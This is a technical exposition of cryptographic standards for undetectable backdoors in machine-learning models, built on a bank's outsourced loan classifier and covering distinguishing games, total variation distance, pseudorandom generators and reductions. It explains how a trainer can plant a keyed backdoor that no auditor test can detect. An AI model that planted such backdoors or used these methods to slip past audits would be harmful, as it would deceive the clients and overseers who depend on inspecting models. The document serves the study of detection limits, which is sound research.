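# Statistical and computational indistinguishability as standards for undetectable tampering with machine-learning models

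## What it means for tampering with a model to be undetectable

Statistical and computational indistinguishability are two standards from cryptography for saying that samples from two sources look alike. In machine learning, they make precise the claim that nobody can detect tampering with a trained model. Under the statistical standard, no test, however long it runs, can distinguish a dishonest trainer's models from the models that honest training would have produced. Under the computational standard, no efficient test can, though a test with unlimited time might. An efficient test runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem and may use randomness.

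Undetectable tampering is a concern whenever one party trains a model for another. Many organisations lack the computing power or expertise to train their own, so they hire a provider or download a model that a stranger has published. They receive a file of weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs, and have only the provider's word for how those numbers were produced.

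### The loan classifier

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a bank that hires a provider, "Snoogle", to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and approves or rejects the loan. Before relying on it, the bank runs the usual held-out test, counting the classifier's mistakes on past applications that Snoogle never saw. This test makes it hard for a provider to hide the error rate of an inaccurate model.

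But the test measures an average over the applications the bank normally receives. Suppose the classifier misbehaves only on inputs that make up a fraction p of normal applications. A test on N applications includes such an input with probability at most Np. If p is one in a billion and the bank tests ten thousand applications, it has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of seeing even one of these bad decisions, and it would probably attribute that one to ordinary error.

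These inputs matter despite their rarity because Snoogle can produce them on purpose in the example. It built the model so that a tiny change to any application, such as to the last digits of the requested amount, guarantees approval. It also sells customers a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them which digits to change.

The bank could look for the mechanism by trying small changes to many applications or by studying the weights. For years researchers searched by trial and error. One group would publish an attack such as BadNets, which plants a backdoor through doctored training data. Another would publish a defence such as spectral signatures, which looks for statistical traces of the doctoring inside the model, and then the next attack would suppress those traces. "Undetectable" in this literature usually meant that an attack had evaded the detectors then available. Goldwasser and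 her co-authors warned that work without formal definitions can end in "cat-and-mouse games". Vinod Vaikuntanathan, one of the four authors, compares the situation in Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* to cryptography in the 1950s and 1960s, before the field had a general theory of security.

*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) credits the 2022 paper with the first formal definition of an undetectable backdoor. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) find that researchers developing later attacks on practical networks still assess stealth with ad hoc measures or against specific named defences.

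### Backdoors and their keys

In the 2022 definition a backdoor consists of two efficient algorithms, Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor is a training procedure. Like any other it learns from samples of a data distribution, but it returns two things: a classifier h̃ and a backdoor key bk, the secret information that makes the mechanism usable. Activate takes an input x and the key and returns a second input x′. For a classifier that outputs −1 or +1, the definition requires

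$$\|x - x'\| \le \gamma \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$$

for every x in a specified set of inputs, where γ limits how far x′ may lie from x. Snoogle would run Backdoor once, keep the key, and run Activate for each paying customer. A second version of the definition covers models that output a number between −1 and 1. There the key holder also chooses a target of −1 or +1, and Activate has to bring the output within a set distance of it.

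The definition so far does not require a backdoor to be hidden. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that compares part of its input with a password stored in its own code. That model has a backdoor, but anyone who reads the code will find the password.

The 2022 definition of a backdoor also leaves open whether outsiders could do the same damage without the key. Ordinary classifiers often have adversarial examples, slightly altered inputs that flip the output, and an attacker can find them by search. A key that lets its holder do no more than such a search adds little. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore include a limit on outsiders in their definition. Their key also has a different function. For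 any input, it lets the holder find another input that the model maps to almost the same output. They require that no efficient algorithm without the key can find even one pair of inputs whose outputs fall within a certain distance, and they count the backdoor as meaningful only if the key holder's pairs come closer than that. From here on, "backdoor" means what these definitions share, a hidden modification meant to give the holder of a secret key control over the model that others lack.

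### The distinguishing game

Cryptographers define "hidden" through a game between a challenger, who runs the experiment, and an auditor (in cryptographic terms, a distinguisher), who must decide where a model came from. Choudhary and colleagues describe the game for trained models, and a slightly more general version runs as follows.

1. The challenger fixes the data distribution, an honest way of producing models and a dishonest one. The auditor knows all three.
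2. The challenger flips a fair coin, and the result decides whether it produces a model honestly or dishonestly.
3. The auditor receives the model. The challenger keeps the coin and any backdoor key secret.
4. The auditor examines the model and guesses how the coin fell.

An auditor who guesses blindly is right half the time, so the score discounts blind luck. The advantage of an auditor is

$$\mathrm{Adv} = |\,2\Pr[\text{correct guess}] - 1\,|,$$

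which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for an auditor who is always right.

The advantage can also be written in terms of how often the auditor raises an alarm, which is often easier to use. Let t be the probability of an alarm on a tampered model and u the probability of an alarm on an honest one. Because the coin is fair, the auditor's test is right with probability ½t + ½(1 − u), and substituting this into the formula gives an advantage of |t − u|. For example, a test that raises an alarm on 60% of tampered models and 50% of honest ones is right 55% of the time and has an advantage of 0.1. A test that always raises an alarm has an advantage of zero because it flags every honest model as well as every tampered one.

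A proof of undetectability has to bound the advantage of every test of the permitted kind, including tests designed with full knowledge of the attack. Showing that an attack evades a list of published detectors is a much weaker result, because it covers only those detectors.

### Undetectable relative to which honest procedure

Training typically starts from random weights, so two honest runs on the same data give different models. The agreed procedure, run with true randomness, therefore produces a probability distribution over models, called the honest distribution. The dishonest procedure produces another, called the tampered distribution, and undetectability is a relation between the two.

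Undetectability is a property of the procedure that produces a model's weights, not of a single file of weights. If the weights are drawn from a normal distribution, honest training could in principle have produced nearly any file, including one in which a backdoor key happens to work. The dishonest procedure produces the same file with a different probability, and a test can detect tampering only through differences between the two probability distributions.

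Any claim of undetectability therefore has to specify its honest procedure, and can depend heavily on that choice. Kalavasis and colleagues prove their result for an honest trainer who first trains a network and then obfuscates it, rewriting it so that it computes the same function but its inner workings are unreadable. They argue that firms have reasons to do this, since readable weights can leak trade secrets and training data. But a bank that ordered an ordinary network would notice at once if it received an obfuscated one. Goldwasser and colleagues make this point about earlier work by Moitra, Mossel and Sandon, whose malicious models are obfuscated programs and do not look like the output of natural training. The kind of obfuscation that Kalavasis and colleagues assume is also far too slow for practical use, according to Bogdanov and colleagues, so few clients today would have agreed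 to such a procedure.

Models that already exist raise a different difficulty, because a pretrained image classifier, for example, is one fixed set of weights, and nobody can write down the distribution it came from. Choudhary and colleagues construct an honest distribution by adding random noise to some of a benign classifier's weights, too little to change its answer on any input. They prove under a hardness assumption that no efficient test separates their backdoored models from these noisy but harmless copies. They argue that any sound detector must clear the harmless copies, so an efficient one cannot reliably catch the backdoored models.

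That argument works for a detector that looks for triggers, but it is not enough for an auditor whose contract prescribes a training procedure without added noise. Such an auditor may reject noisy weights simply because the agreed procedure would not have produced them, and the theorem does not establish whether the noise is noticeable.

### What the auditor sees and what the auditor can compute

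The game leaves open how the auditor examines the model. Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish three levels of access.

With **white-box access** the auditor receives the full description of the model, including every weight and connection. With **black-box access** the auditor may only submit inputs and read outputs. With **statistic-only access** the auditor learns nothing except certain averages over the data distribution. If 𝒬 is the set of quantities that the auditor may average, a backdoor is undetectable at this level up to an error ε when

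$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[q(h(X),Y)] - \mathbb{E}[q(\tilde h(X),Y)]\,\big| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{for every } q \in \mathcal{Q},$$

where h is the honest model, h̃ the tampered one, and (X, Y) a random input with its correct label. The error rate is one such average, so the bank's held-out test belongs here.

Quanta Magazine matches the two richer levels to two reasons for outsourcing. A company without machine-learning staff hands over its data, leaves the choice of network to the provider, and tries out the finished product as a black box. A company that knows exactly which architecture and training procedure it wants, and only lacks the computers, can specify both and then inspect every weight. (Elsewhere in the security literature "black-box" and "white-box" often describe what an attacker knows. Here they describe what the auditor sees.)

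Anyone who has the weights can also run the model, so a backdoor that white-box auditors cannot detect is also undetectable to black-box auditors. The converse does not hold, since the 2022 paper contains a backdoor that no efficient black-box auditor can detect but that may be obvious to someone who inspects the weights. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) reports white-box and black-box tests separately because passing only one kind would not support the stronger claim.

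Standards of undetectability vary in how much access to the model and how much computing time they allow the auditor. The statistical and computational standards differ in computing time. The table shows what an auditor could do at each combination of access and computing time.

| Access | Efficient auditor | Unbounded auditor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statistic-only | Compares error rates and other averages | Compares the same averages, since more computing time reveals no new ones |
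| Black-box | Tries a limited number of inputs, choosing each in light of earlier answers | Tries every possible input and tabulates the model's entire behaviour |
| White-box | Reads all weights and runs any polynomial-time analysis on them | Reads all weights and checks every possible backdoor key |

The word "statistical" can make it easy to confuse the axes. Collins and colleagues write that the backdoored weights must be "statistically indistinguishable" from clean ones, and they run several statistical tests that find no difference. But the theorem behind their code gives only computational indistinguishability, as they state elsewhere in the paper. Their tests are efficient algorithms, and the failure of a few such algorithms to find a difference is no evidence about what an auditor with unlimited computing power would find.

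### The two notions as formulas

Hₙ denotes the honest distribution and Tₙ the tampered one. The security parameter n grows with the size of the problem, such as the length of the inputs. Adv_A(n) denotes the advantage of a test A in the game between Hₙ and Tₙ.

A backdoor is **computationally undetectable** when

$$\mathrm{Adv}_A(n) \le n^{-\omega(1)} \quad\text{for every efficient test } A.$$

The right-hand side is a negligible quantity, meaning that it eventually drops below 1/p(n) for every polynomial p. For example, 1/2ⁿ is negligible but 1/n¹⁰ is not. Proofs of computational indistinguishability depend on a hardness assumption, an unproved claim that no efficient algorithm solves a given problem. The 2022 paper defines undetectability only in this computational sense, at the black-box and white-box levels.

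A backdoor is **statistically undetectable** when

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(H_n, T_n) = \max_{A}\,\mathrm{Adv}_A(n) = o(1),$$

where the maximum runs over all tests, efficient or not, and o(1) stands for a quantity that tends to zero as n grows. The symbol d_TV denotes total variation distance, the largest advantage that any test can reach. Bogdanov and colleagues adopt this condition in 2026 for white-box access, so the distance covers the complete descriptions of the models.

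Under either condition, the bank's first check was bound to fail. Measuring accuracy on held-out data is an efficient test, so an undetectable backdoor must leave accuracy almost unchanged, and only a vanishingly small fraction of normal inputs can trigger it.

Both conditions describe what happens as n grows without limit. A delivered model has a fixed size, and neither formula gives a number for that size until someone works out the constants.

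The formulas also differ in how small the advantage must be. If they used the same threshold, statistical undetectability would imply computational undetectability, because the efficient tests are among all tests, but this implication fails with the thresholds as written. Bogdanov and colleagues give an efficient test against their own construction whose advantage is on the order of √(m/n), where the network's first layer compresses n input numbers into m. If m is 100 and n is a million, the advantage is about 0.01, ignoring constants. The advantage tends to zero as long as m grows more slowly than n, so their backdoor meets the statistical standard. But the advantage shrinks too slowly to be negligible, so the backdoor narrowly misses the computational standard of 2022.

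## What closeness in total variation distance guarantees against every test

Any test of a delivered model can be described by the list of weight files that would make the auditor raise an alarm, whether the auditor reads the weights, queries the model or analyzes it some other way. The test's advantage is how much more often dishonest training produces a file on that list than honest training does. Total variation distance, which cryptographers also call statistical distance or statistical difference, is the largest advantage any test can have.

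### The best possible test

Let H(w) be the probability that honest training produces the file w, and T(w) the probability that dishonest training does. Then

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(H,T) = \tfrac12 \sum_w |T(w) - H(w)|.$$

For continuous weights, the formula uses densities instead of probabilities and an integral instead of a sum. An example with four possible files shows why the formula gives the largest advantage.

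| File | Honest probability | Tampered probability | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.40 | 0.43 | +0.03 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.32 | +0.02 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.17 | −0.03 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.02 |

Adding a file to the alarm list changes the gap between the two alarm rates by the number in the last column. The gap is largest when the list contains A and B, which dishonest training produces more often, and leaves out C and D. The auditor then raises an alarm on 75% of tampered models and 70% of honest ones, an advantage of 0.05. The differences sum to zero because each column of probabilities sums to 1, so the positive differences make up half of the total absolute difference. Randomising the test does not help the auditor, because its advantage is at most an average of the advantages of fixed lists.

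The test that alarms on A and B is the likelihood-ratio test, which raises an alarm whenever T(w)/H(w) is at least 1. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which the lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) prove, expresses its optimality in terms of errors. Every test satisfies

$$\Pr[\text{alarm} \mid \text{honest}] + \Pr[\text{no alarm} \mid \text{tampered}] \;\ge\; \sum_w \min(H(w),T(w)) = 1 - d_{\mathrm{TV}}(H,T),$$

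and the likelihood-ratio test achieves equality. In the toy case its error rates are 0.70 and 0.25, which sum to 0.95. The lemma holds whether or not anyone can compute the ratio. For a real network the computation might take longer than the age of the universe, but the bound covers that test and every cruder one.

### An audit at distance 0.05

If the distributions of honest and tampered models are at total variation distance 0.05, an auditor who is equally likely to receive either kind guesses correctly at most 52.5% of the time. Auditors usually care more about false alarms, since rejecting an honest provider's model is expensive. A test that flags a fraction u of honest models catches at most a fraction u + 0.05 of tampered ones, so a test with a 1% false-alarm rate catches at most 6% of them.

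The probability that a flagged model has been tampered with depends on how common tampering is. Suppose that 1 model in 100 is tampered and the auditor examines 10,000 models. The test catches at most 6 of the 100 tampered models and flags 99 of the 9,900 honest ones. An alarm therefore raises the probability of tampering from 1% to at most 6/105, or about 5.7%. A clean result is even less informative, lowering the probability from 1% to 0.95% at best.

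The 5.7% figure applies to a test with a 1% false-alarm rate, and other tests can produce stronger evidence in rare cases. At a distance of 0.05, 5% of tampered models could carry a mark that honest training never produces. An auditor who looked only for that mark would miss 95% of tampered models, but each alarm would be conclusive. A trainer who fears being caught even once therefore needs a smaller distance or a different kind of bound.

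### Later training and analysis cannot increase the distance

An auditor might hope to amplify a faint difference, for example by training the model further or by running a sophisticated analysis of its internal activity. The data processing inequality rules this out. For any procedure A that takes a model as its input,

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(A(H), A(T)) \le d_{\mathrm{TV}}(H,T).$$

Suppose that the distance is 0.05 and that some test has an advantage of 0.08 on models after further training. Then training the original models further and applying this test would be a test of the original models with an advantage of 0.08, which is impossible because no test's advantage can exceed the distance. Sahai and Vadhan, in *Manipulating Statistical Difference*, also prove the inequality for randomised procedures. The procedure's random numbers have the same distribution whichever way the coin fell, so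 they carry no information about the model's origin.

The same inequality makes it easier to prove that tampering is undetectable. A dishonest trainer can tamper with one early step, such as the random numbers for a network's first layer, and then follow the agreed procedure exactly. If the tampered first layer is close to an honest one in total variation distance, the finished network is also close to an honestly trained one, however long and complicated the remaining training is. Bogdanov and colleagues use this argument to extend their result from one random matrix to a deep network.

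The data processing inequality applies only if the remaining steps treat honest and tampered models alike. If the trainer uses the backdoor key again during later training, the two models go through different procedures and the inequality no longer applies. It also covers only what an auditor can extract from the model. If the auditor also has a training log, the relevant distance is between pairs of model and log, which can be larger than the distance between models.

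### Flaws that nobody can test for

Let F be any property that a model either has or lacks. The models with property F form one of the lists over which total variation distance takes its maximum, so

$$|\Pr_{T}[F] - \Pr_{H}[F]| \le d_{\mathrm{TV}}(H,T).$$

If honest models have a flaw with probability p, tampered models have it with a probability between p − d and p + d, where d is the total variation distance. The bound holds even if no one can check for the flaw. For the bank, the flaw might be that changing the last digits of the amount turns a rejection into an approval for at least one loan application. A brute-force check would have to go through every possible application. If 30% of honest models have this flaw and the distance is 0.05, between 25% and 35% of tampered models have it.

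The bound also applies from tampered models to honest ones. If every tampered model has a backdoor key that works on it, then at a distance of 0.05 at least 95% of honest models have one too, because having a working key is a property of the weights. A statistically undetectable backdoor therefore cannot depend on a weakness that honest models usually lack. The trainer learns where the weakness lies, and closeness in total variation distance does not limit that knowledge.

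The average of any score between 0 and 1 differs between the two distributions by at most their total variation distance d, according to a lemma in *Lecture Note on LCSSX's Lower Bounds for Non-Adaptive Distribution-free Property Testing* (2020). In an example from Bogdanov and colleagues, an honestly trained classifier is 99% accurate, so its backdoored version must be at least 99% − d accurate. If the 99% is an average over training runs, the bound also applies to an average. An average accuracy of 94% could mean that every tampered model is slightly worse, or that one in twenty is useless and the rest are as good as honest ones.

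The guarantee is weakest for rare flaws, because the distance bounds the difference between two probabilities but not their ratio. If one honest model in a million has a dangerous flaw, a distance of 0.05 still allows about one tampered model in twenty to have it.

### Pooling several models

An auditor who has several models from the same provider can combine the evidence. Suppose that either all k models are honest or all are tampered, and that the provider trains each one independently, with fresh randomness and a fresh key. To compare the two cases, exchange honest models for tampered ones one at a time. Each exchange moves the joint distribution by at most d, so the total distance is at most kd. Sahai and Vadhan prove this together with a bound in the other direction:

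$$1 - 2e^{-kd^2/2} \;\le\; d_{\mathrm{TV}}(H^k, T^k) \;\le\; kd,$$

where Hᵏ and Tᵏ are the distributions of k independent models. The lower bound comes from a simple test that counts how many of the k models fall on the best alarm list for a single model. At d = 0.05 the upper bound reaches 1 with 20 models and from then on excludes nothing. The lower bound guarantees an advantage of 0.9 only from about 2,400 models. Between these numbers, the outcome depends on how the two distributions differ.

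Two examples with the same distance of 0.05 show how wide the range is. In the first, 5% of tampered models carry a mark that no honest model has, and the distributions otherwise agree. In the second, every tampered model differs a little. Some measurable quantity is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0 for honest models and about 0.125 for tampered ones. The table gives the largest advantage that any test of k models can reach.

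| Models pooled | Upper bound kd | Rare mark | Small Gaussian shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| 400 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

With the rare mark, the auditor's advantage at first grows almost in proportion to k, the number of models, because each new model is another chance to find the mark. For the Gaussian shift, the auditor does best by averaging the k measurements. Averaging leaves the shift unchanged and shrinks the random spread by a factor of √k, so the ratio of shift to spread grows in proportion to √k, and doubling it takes four times as many models.

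Sometimes a second model does not increase the auditor's advantage at all. In an example that Sahai and Vadhan credit to the computer scientist Madhu Sudan, adapted here to a distance of 0.05, a harmless feature appears in 47.5% of honest models and 52.5% of tampered ones. The best advantage with two models is still 0.05, because finding the feature in exactly one of them is equally likely whether both are honest or both are tampered with.

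A different measure, the squared Hellinger distance, predicts how many models an auditor needs, up to a constant factor. It is the sum of (√T(w) − √H(w))² over all files w. *The Structure of Optimal Private Tests for Simple Hypotheses* (2018) cites the classical result that this distance determines how many samples the best test needs to reach an advantage of two thirds. The distance is about 0.05 for the rare mark, where the auditor needs 22 models, and about 0.004 for the Gaussian shift, where the auditor needs about 240.

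All of these bounds assume independent models. A provider who reuses a backdoor key or random numbers can lose the protection entirely. In an extreme case, a dishonest provider draws one file from exactly the honest distribution and delivers it twice. Each copy on its own follows the honest distribution, but a test that compares the two can detect the reuse.

### Perfect, negligible, vanishing and constant distance

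Pooling shows why it matters how fast the distance shrinks as the security parameter n grows.

A perfect match has distance zero, so examining more independent models does not help the auditor. Bogdanov and colleagues note that some constructions in number-theoretic cryptography, such as a hash function due to Pedersen, meet this standard because they are exactly symmetric.

A negligible distance stays negligible when the auditor pools any polynomial number of models, because a polynomial times a negligible quantity is still negligible. This is one reason cryptographers prefer negligible distance as a standard.

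A **vanishing** distance tends to zero but may do so slowly. If it equals 1/√n, the lower bound above guarantees an advantage of 0.9 once the auditor has 6n independent models. That number is feasible in theory because it is polynomial in n, but if n is a million, the auditor would need six million separately trained networks from one provider.

A total variation distance that stays constant as models grow, such as 0.05, does not meet the statistical standard. A fixed number of models is enough to expose the provider's tampering, however large each model is.

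### How to prove that two distributions are close

Calculating the distance directly is rarely possible, because the sum runs over every weight file that training could produce. Sahai and Vadhan (2003), in *A Complete Problem for Statistical Zero Knowledge*, showed that even deciding whether two efficiently samplable distributions are close together or far apart is at least as hard as every problem in a class called SZK. One such problem is recognising squares modulo a large composite number whose factors are unknown, which cryptographers assume no efficient algorithm can do. Under that assumption, no efficient program can take the code of two arbitrary training procedures and reliably tell whether their outputs are close.

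A proof of closeness therefore has to use the structure of the particular distributions, and it usually bounds a more convenient quantity. One such quantity is the Rényi divergence of order 2,

$$D_2(T\,\|\,H) = \ln \sum_w \frac{T(w)^2}{H(w)} = \ln \mathbb{E}_{w\sim H}\!\left[\left(\frac{T(w)}{H(w)}\right)^{2}\right],$$

the logarithm of the average squared likelihood ratio on honest models. It is zero when the distributions are identical. It contains no absolute values, so it is often possible to work it out by algebra when the total variation distance is out of reach.

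Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, collect the properties that make it useful. Order 2 belongs to a family of divergences that never decrease as the order rises, and order 1 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL(T‖H) = Σ T(w) ln(T(w)/H(w)). Pinsker's inequality connects the Kullback–Leibler divergence to total variation distance, which gives the chain

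$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(H,T) \le \sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T\|H)} \le \sqrt{\tfrac12 D_2(T\|H)}.$$

For instance, a divergence D₂ of 0.005 guarantees a distance of at most 0.05. The bound can be loose. For the four files in the toy case, D₂ is about 0.012, so the chain gives a bound of 0.077, although the true distance is 0.05. Bogdanov and colleagues use this chain to prove that their backdoored networks are close to honest ones.

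Rényi divergence also gives a better bound for pooled models, because the divergences of independent models add. If one model has divergence D₂, then k models have divergence kD₂, and their distance is at most √(kD₂/2). With D₂ = 0.005 and 100 models, this limits the advantage to 0.5, whereas the general bound kd would be 5, which is uninformative because the advantage cannot exceed 1. The same calculation with the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives the square root in the Gaussian example. Each model there contributes μ²/2, where μ is the shift in standard deviations, so the distance for k models is at most μ√k/2.

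A bound on D₂ also closes most of the gap for rare events. Bogdanov and colleagues include a standard inequality which implies that

$$\Pr_T[E] \le \sqrt{e^{D_2(T\|H)}\,\Pr_H[E]}$$

for every event E. If E never happens under honest training, it never happens under dishonest training either, so a finite D₂ rules out the conclusive marks that a distance of 0.05 permits. For a flaw that affects one honest model in a million, a D₂ of 0.005 limits the rate among tampered models to about one in a thousand. The distance alone would allow one in twenty.

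### No hardness assumption, and what could still go wrong

These arguments don't limit the auditor's computing time, so proofs of closeness need no hardness assumption. A new algorithm or a quantum computer may let an auditor run a better test, but the bound already covers that test. If a model's distance from honest training is 0.05 at delivery, no later test of the same file can have an advantage above 0.05.

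The guarantee depends on whether the real training procedures match the distributions in the theorem. One way they can differ is in their randomness, because computers usually expand a short random seed into a long stream of pseudorandom numbers. A 256-bit seed can lead to at most 2²⁵⁶ different initial weight files, a tiny fraction of those that true randomness could produce. An unbounded auditor could try every seed and see whether any reproduces the file. If the honest trainer uses a pseudorandom generator and the dishonest trainer does not reproduce its output distribution, the distance between their models can be close to 1, even if it would be almost zero with true randomness. Efficient auditors may still be unable to detect the difference, but that claim depends on a hardness assumption about the generator.

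## Why limits on computation make more tampering undetectable

When a computer expands a short random seed into the long stream of numbers that training needs, an auditor with unlimited computing power can tell that the numbers came from a seed by trying every possible one. For a seed of ordinary length, nobody could finish that search. The computational standard excludes tests that take this much computation, so it can class tampering as undetectable even when the distributions of honest and tampered models barely overlap.

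### A generator with a 128-bit seed

A pseudorandom generator is an efficient algorithm that stretches a short random seed into a longer string which no efficient test can distinguish from truly random bits. Suppose a generator G turns 128 random bits into 256. Truly random bits can form any of 2²⁵⁶ strings, but G can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of them. A test that raises an alarm on exactly those strings flags everything that comes from G and at most one truly random string in 2¹²⁸. Therefore

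$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(G(U_{128}),\,U_{256}) \;\ge\; 1 - 2^{-128},$$

where U₁₂₈ and U₂₅₆ are uniformly random strings of 128 and 256 bits. The largest possible distance is 1.

The test is hard to run. The only known method that works against every such generator is to try each seed in turn and compare its output with the string. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ seeds, so a machine that tried a billion billion per second would need more than ten trillion years to try them all. If different seeds give different outputs, an auditor who stops after 2⁸⁰ seeds has an advantage of only about 2⁻⁴⁸, or one in 280 trillion. A particular generator may have a weakness that allows a much faster test. Calling G secure means claiming that it has no such weakness.

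No deterministic method can stretch a short seed into a long string that looks random to an observer with unlimited computing power, a limit that the lecture notes *Goldreich-Levin & Computational Indistinguishability* trace to Claude Shannon's work on information theory.

A small total variation distance limits how much two distributions can differ in any property, even one that nobody can check for. Computational indistinguishability limits the difference only for properties that an efficient algorithm can check. For example, strings from G are computationally indistinguishable from random strings, even though random strings are almost never on G's list of outputs. A computationally undetectable backdoor can therefore depend on a weakness that honestly trained models lack altogether.

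### From encryption to a general definition

The idea of judging secrecy by efficient tests comes from encryption. In *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, Goldwasser and Micali (1982) pointed out that a function can be hard to invert and still leak part of its input. For a large prime p and a suitable number g, nobody knows an efficient way to recover x from gˣ modulo p. But anyone can tell whether x is even, because x is even exactly when gˣ is a square modulo p, which is easy to check. In a card game played over the telephone, a one-bit leak like this could reveal a card's colour.

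They therefore required that an eavesdropper learn nothing useful. Suppose that some easily computed yes-or-no property holds for a fraction p of messages, with p at least ½. An eavesdropper who always guesses "yes" is right with probability p without looking at the encrypted message. The encryption is secure if, for every such property, no efficient eavesdropper who sees the encrypted message can be right with probability p + ε, for any non-negligible ε. Their scheme achieves this by choosing at random among many possible encodings of each message. They proved it secure on the assumption that no efficient algorithm can recognise squares modulo a large composite number whose factors are unknown.

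In the same year, Andrew Yao defined computational indistinguishability for arbitrary pairs of distributions (Goldreich, 1990, *A Note on Computational Indistinguishability*). The computational standard for white-box access applies Yao's condition to complete descriptions of honest and tampered models.

### What Goldreich's theorem requires

Nobody has proved that any pseudorandom generator withstands every efficient test. Cryptographers derive generators from a simpler assumption, that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert on average (Goldreich and Izsak, 2012). Multiplying two large random primes is a candidate, since nobody knows an efficient classical algorithm for recovering the primes from their product. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby showed that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do.

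A proof that one-way functions exist would also prove P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, finding a solution would be easy whenever checking one is easy. Anyone can check a proposed inverse by computing the function, so every efficiently computable function would be easy to invert. As Kalavasis and colleagues note, there are candidate one-way functions, but a theorem that uses one-way functions has to assume they exist.

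Tampering that is undetectable only because computation is limited requires this assumption. Honest and dishonest trainers need procedures they can run, so the distributions of their models must be efficiently samplable. Goldreich proved in 1990 that two efficiently samplable distributions can be statistically far apart but computationally indistinguishable if and only if pseudorandom generators exist. Here "far apart" means that the distance stays above 1/n^c for some constant c and all large n. Goldreich and Krawczyk had used a counting argument to find two distributions that are statistically far apart but computationally indistinguishable without any unproved assumption, but no efficient algorithm can sample from both of them.

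One direction follows from the example of G, since a generator's output and truly random strings are such a pair. Goldreich proves the other direction by building a generator from any suitable pair X and Y.

1. Bundle many independent samples of X together, and do the same with Y. With enough samples, an unbounded test can tell the two kinds of bundle apart almost perfectly, but an efficient test still cannot.
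2. Flip a coin. On heads, output a 0 followed by a bundle of X. On tails, output a 1 followed by a bundle of Y.
3. Compare this with a version in which the leading bit is a fresh random bit, unrelated to the bundle. No efficient test can tell the versions apart, because it would have to recognise which kind of bundle goes with which bit.
4. In the original version the bundle almost determines the leading bit, so that bit adds almost no randomness. In the altered version it adds a full bit. The original therefore looks to every efficient test as if it contained more randomness than it does, a property called false entropy.
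5. Apply a hashing technique of Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby, which converts false entropy into a pseudorandom generator.

Both trainers are efficient, so the theorem applies to their models whenever an efficient program can also generate the training data. If one-way functions did not exist, some efficient test would detect, with non-negligible advantage, any white-box tampering that changed the distribution of models by a noticeable amount. If one-way functions do exist, then some pairs of distributions differ noticeably but cannot be told apart by any efficient test. This does not guarantee that any such pair consists of honest networks and usefully backdoored ones of the kind a client ordered.

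### Proof by reduction

A proof of computational undetectability covers every efficient test at once. It uses a reduction, which turns any efficient test that detects the tampering into an efficient algorithm for a problem that researchers assume has none.

Suppose a contract requires training with truly random bits, but the provider secretly uses the output of G instead. If an auditor's test had an advantage of 0.1 against this provider's models, it could also be used to break G. Given a string of unknown origin, we could train a model using the string as the source of random bits, then flag the string if the auditor's test flags the model. A truly random string produces an honest model and a string from G produces one of the provider's, so this procedure has an advantage of 0.1 against G. It takes only as long as training and the auditor's test combined, so it is efficient if both of them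 are. Since G is secure by assumption, no efficient test with this advantage can exist.

The argument is the computational counterpart of the data processing inequality, under which processing two distributions in the same way cannot increase the total variation distance between them. Under the computational standard, the processing must be efficient because the reduction has to run it. A trainer who tampers with the random numbers and then follows the agreed procedure has the same protection as before, but only against efficient auditors and only while the assumption holds.

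A reduction shows that detecting the backdoor is at least as hard as solving some underlying problem, though not that the problem itself is hard. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that defences such as spectral signatures must fail against the white-box backdoors they construct, unless those defences also solve a lattice problem or find planted cliques, both of which are discussed below.

### The hybrid argument

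If the total variation distance between honest and tampered models is fixed and nonzero, an auditor with unlimited computation can eventually detect tampering by pooling models from one provider. But if efficient auditors have only a negligible advantage at telling a single honest model from a tampered one, pooling barely helps them, even when the distance is close to 1. The proof, known as the hybrid argument, uses collections that mix honest and tampered models.

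Take k models and let aᵢ be the probability that a test raises an alarm when the first i are tampered and the rest are honest. The test's advantage on the whole collection is

$$|a_k - a_0| \;=\; \Big|\sum_{i=1}^{k} (a_i - a_{i-1})\Big|.$$

Consecutive collections differ in only one model, so an auditor can turn this test into a test of a single model. The auditor puts the model being examined at a random position, generates tampered models for the earlier positions and honest models for the later ones, and runs the original test. The difference between the alarm rates for a tampered model and an honest one, averaged over the positions, is exactly 1/k of the original advantage.

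If efficient tests have an advantage of at most 2⁻⁸⁰ on one model, their advantage on a million models is at most about 2⁻⁶⁰. A negligible advantage stays negligible for any polynomial number of models. For a concrete bound on k models, the single-model bound must hold for tests that run long enough to generate the other k − 1 models.

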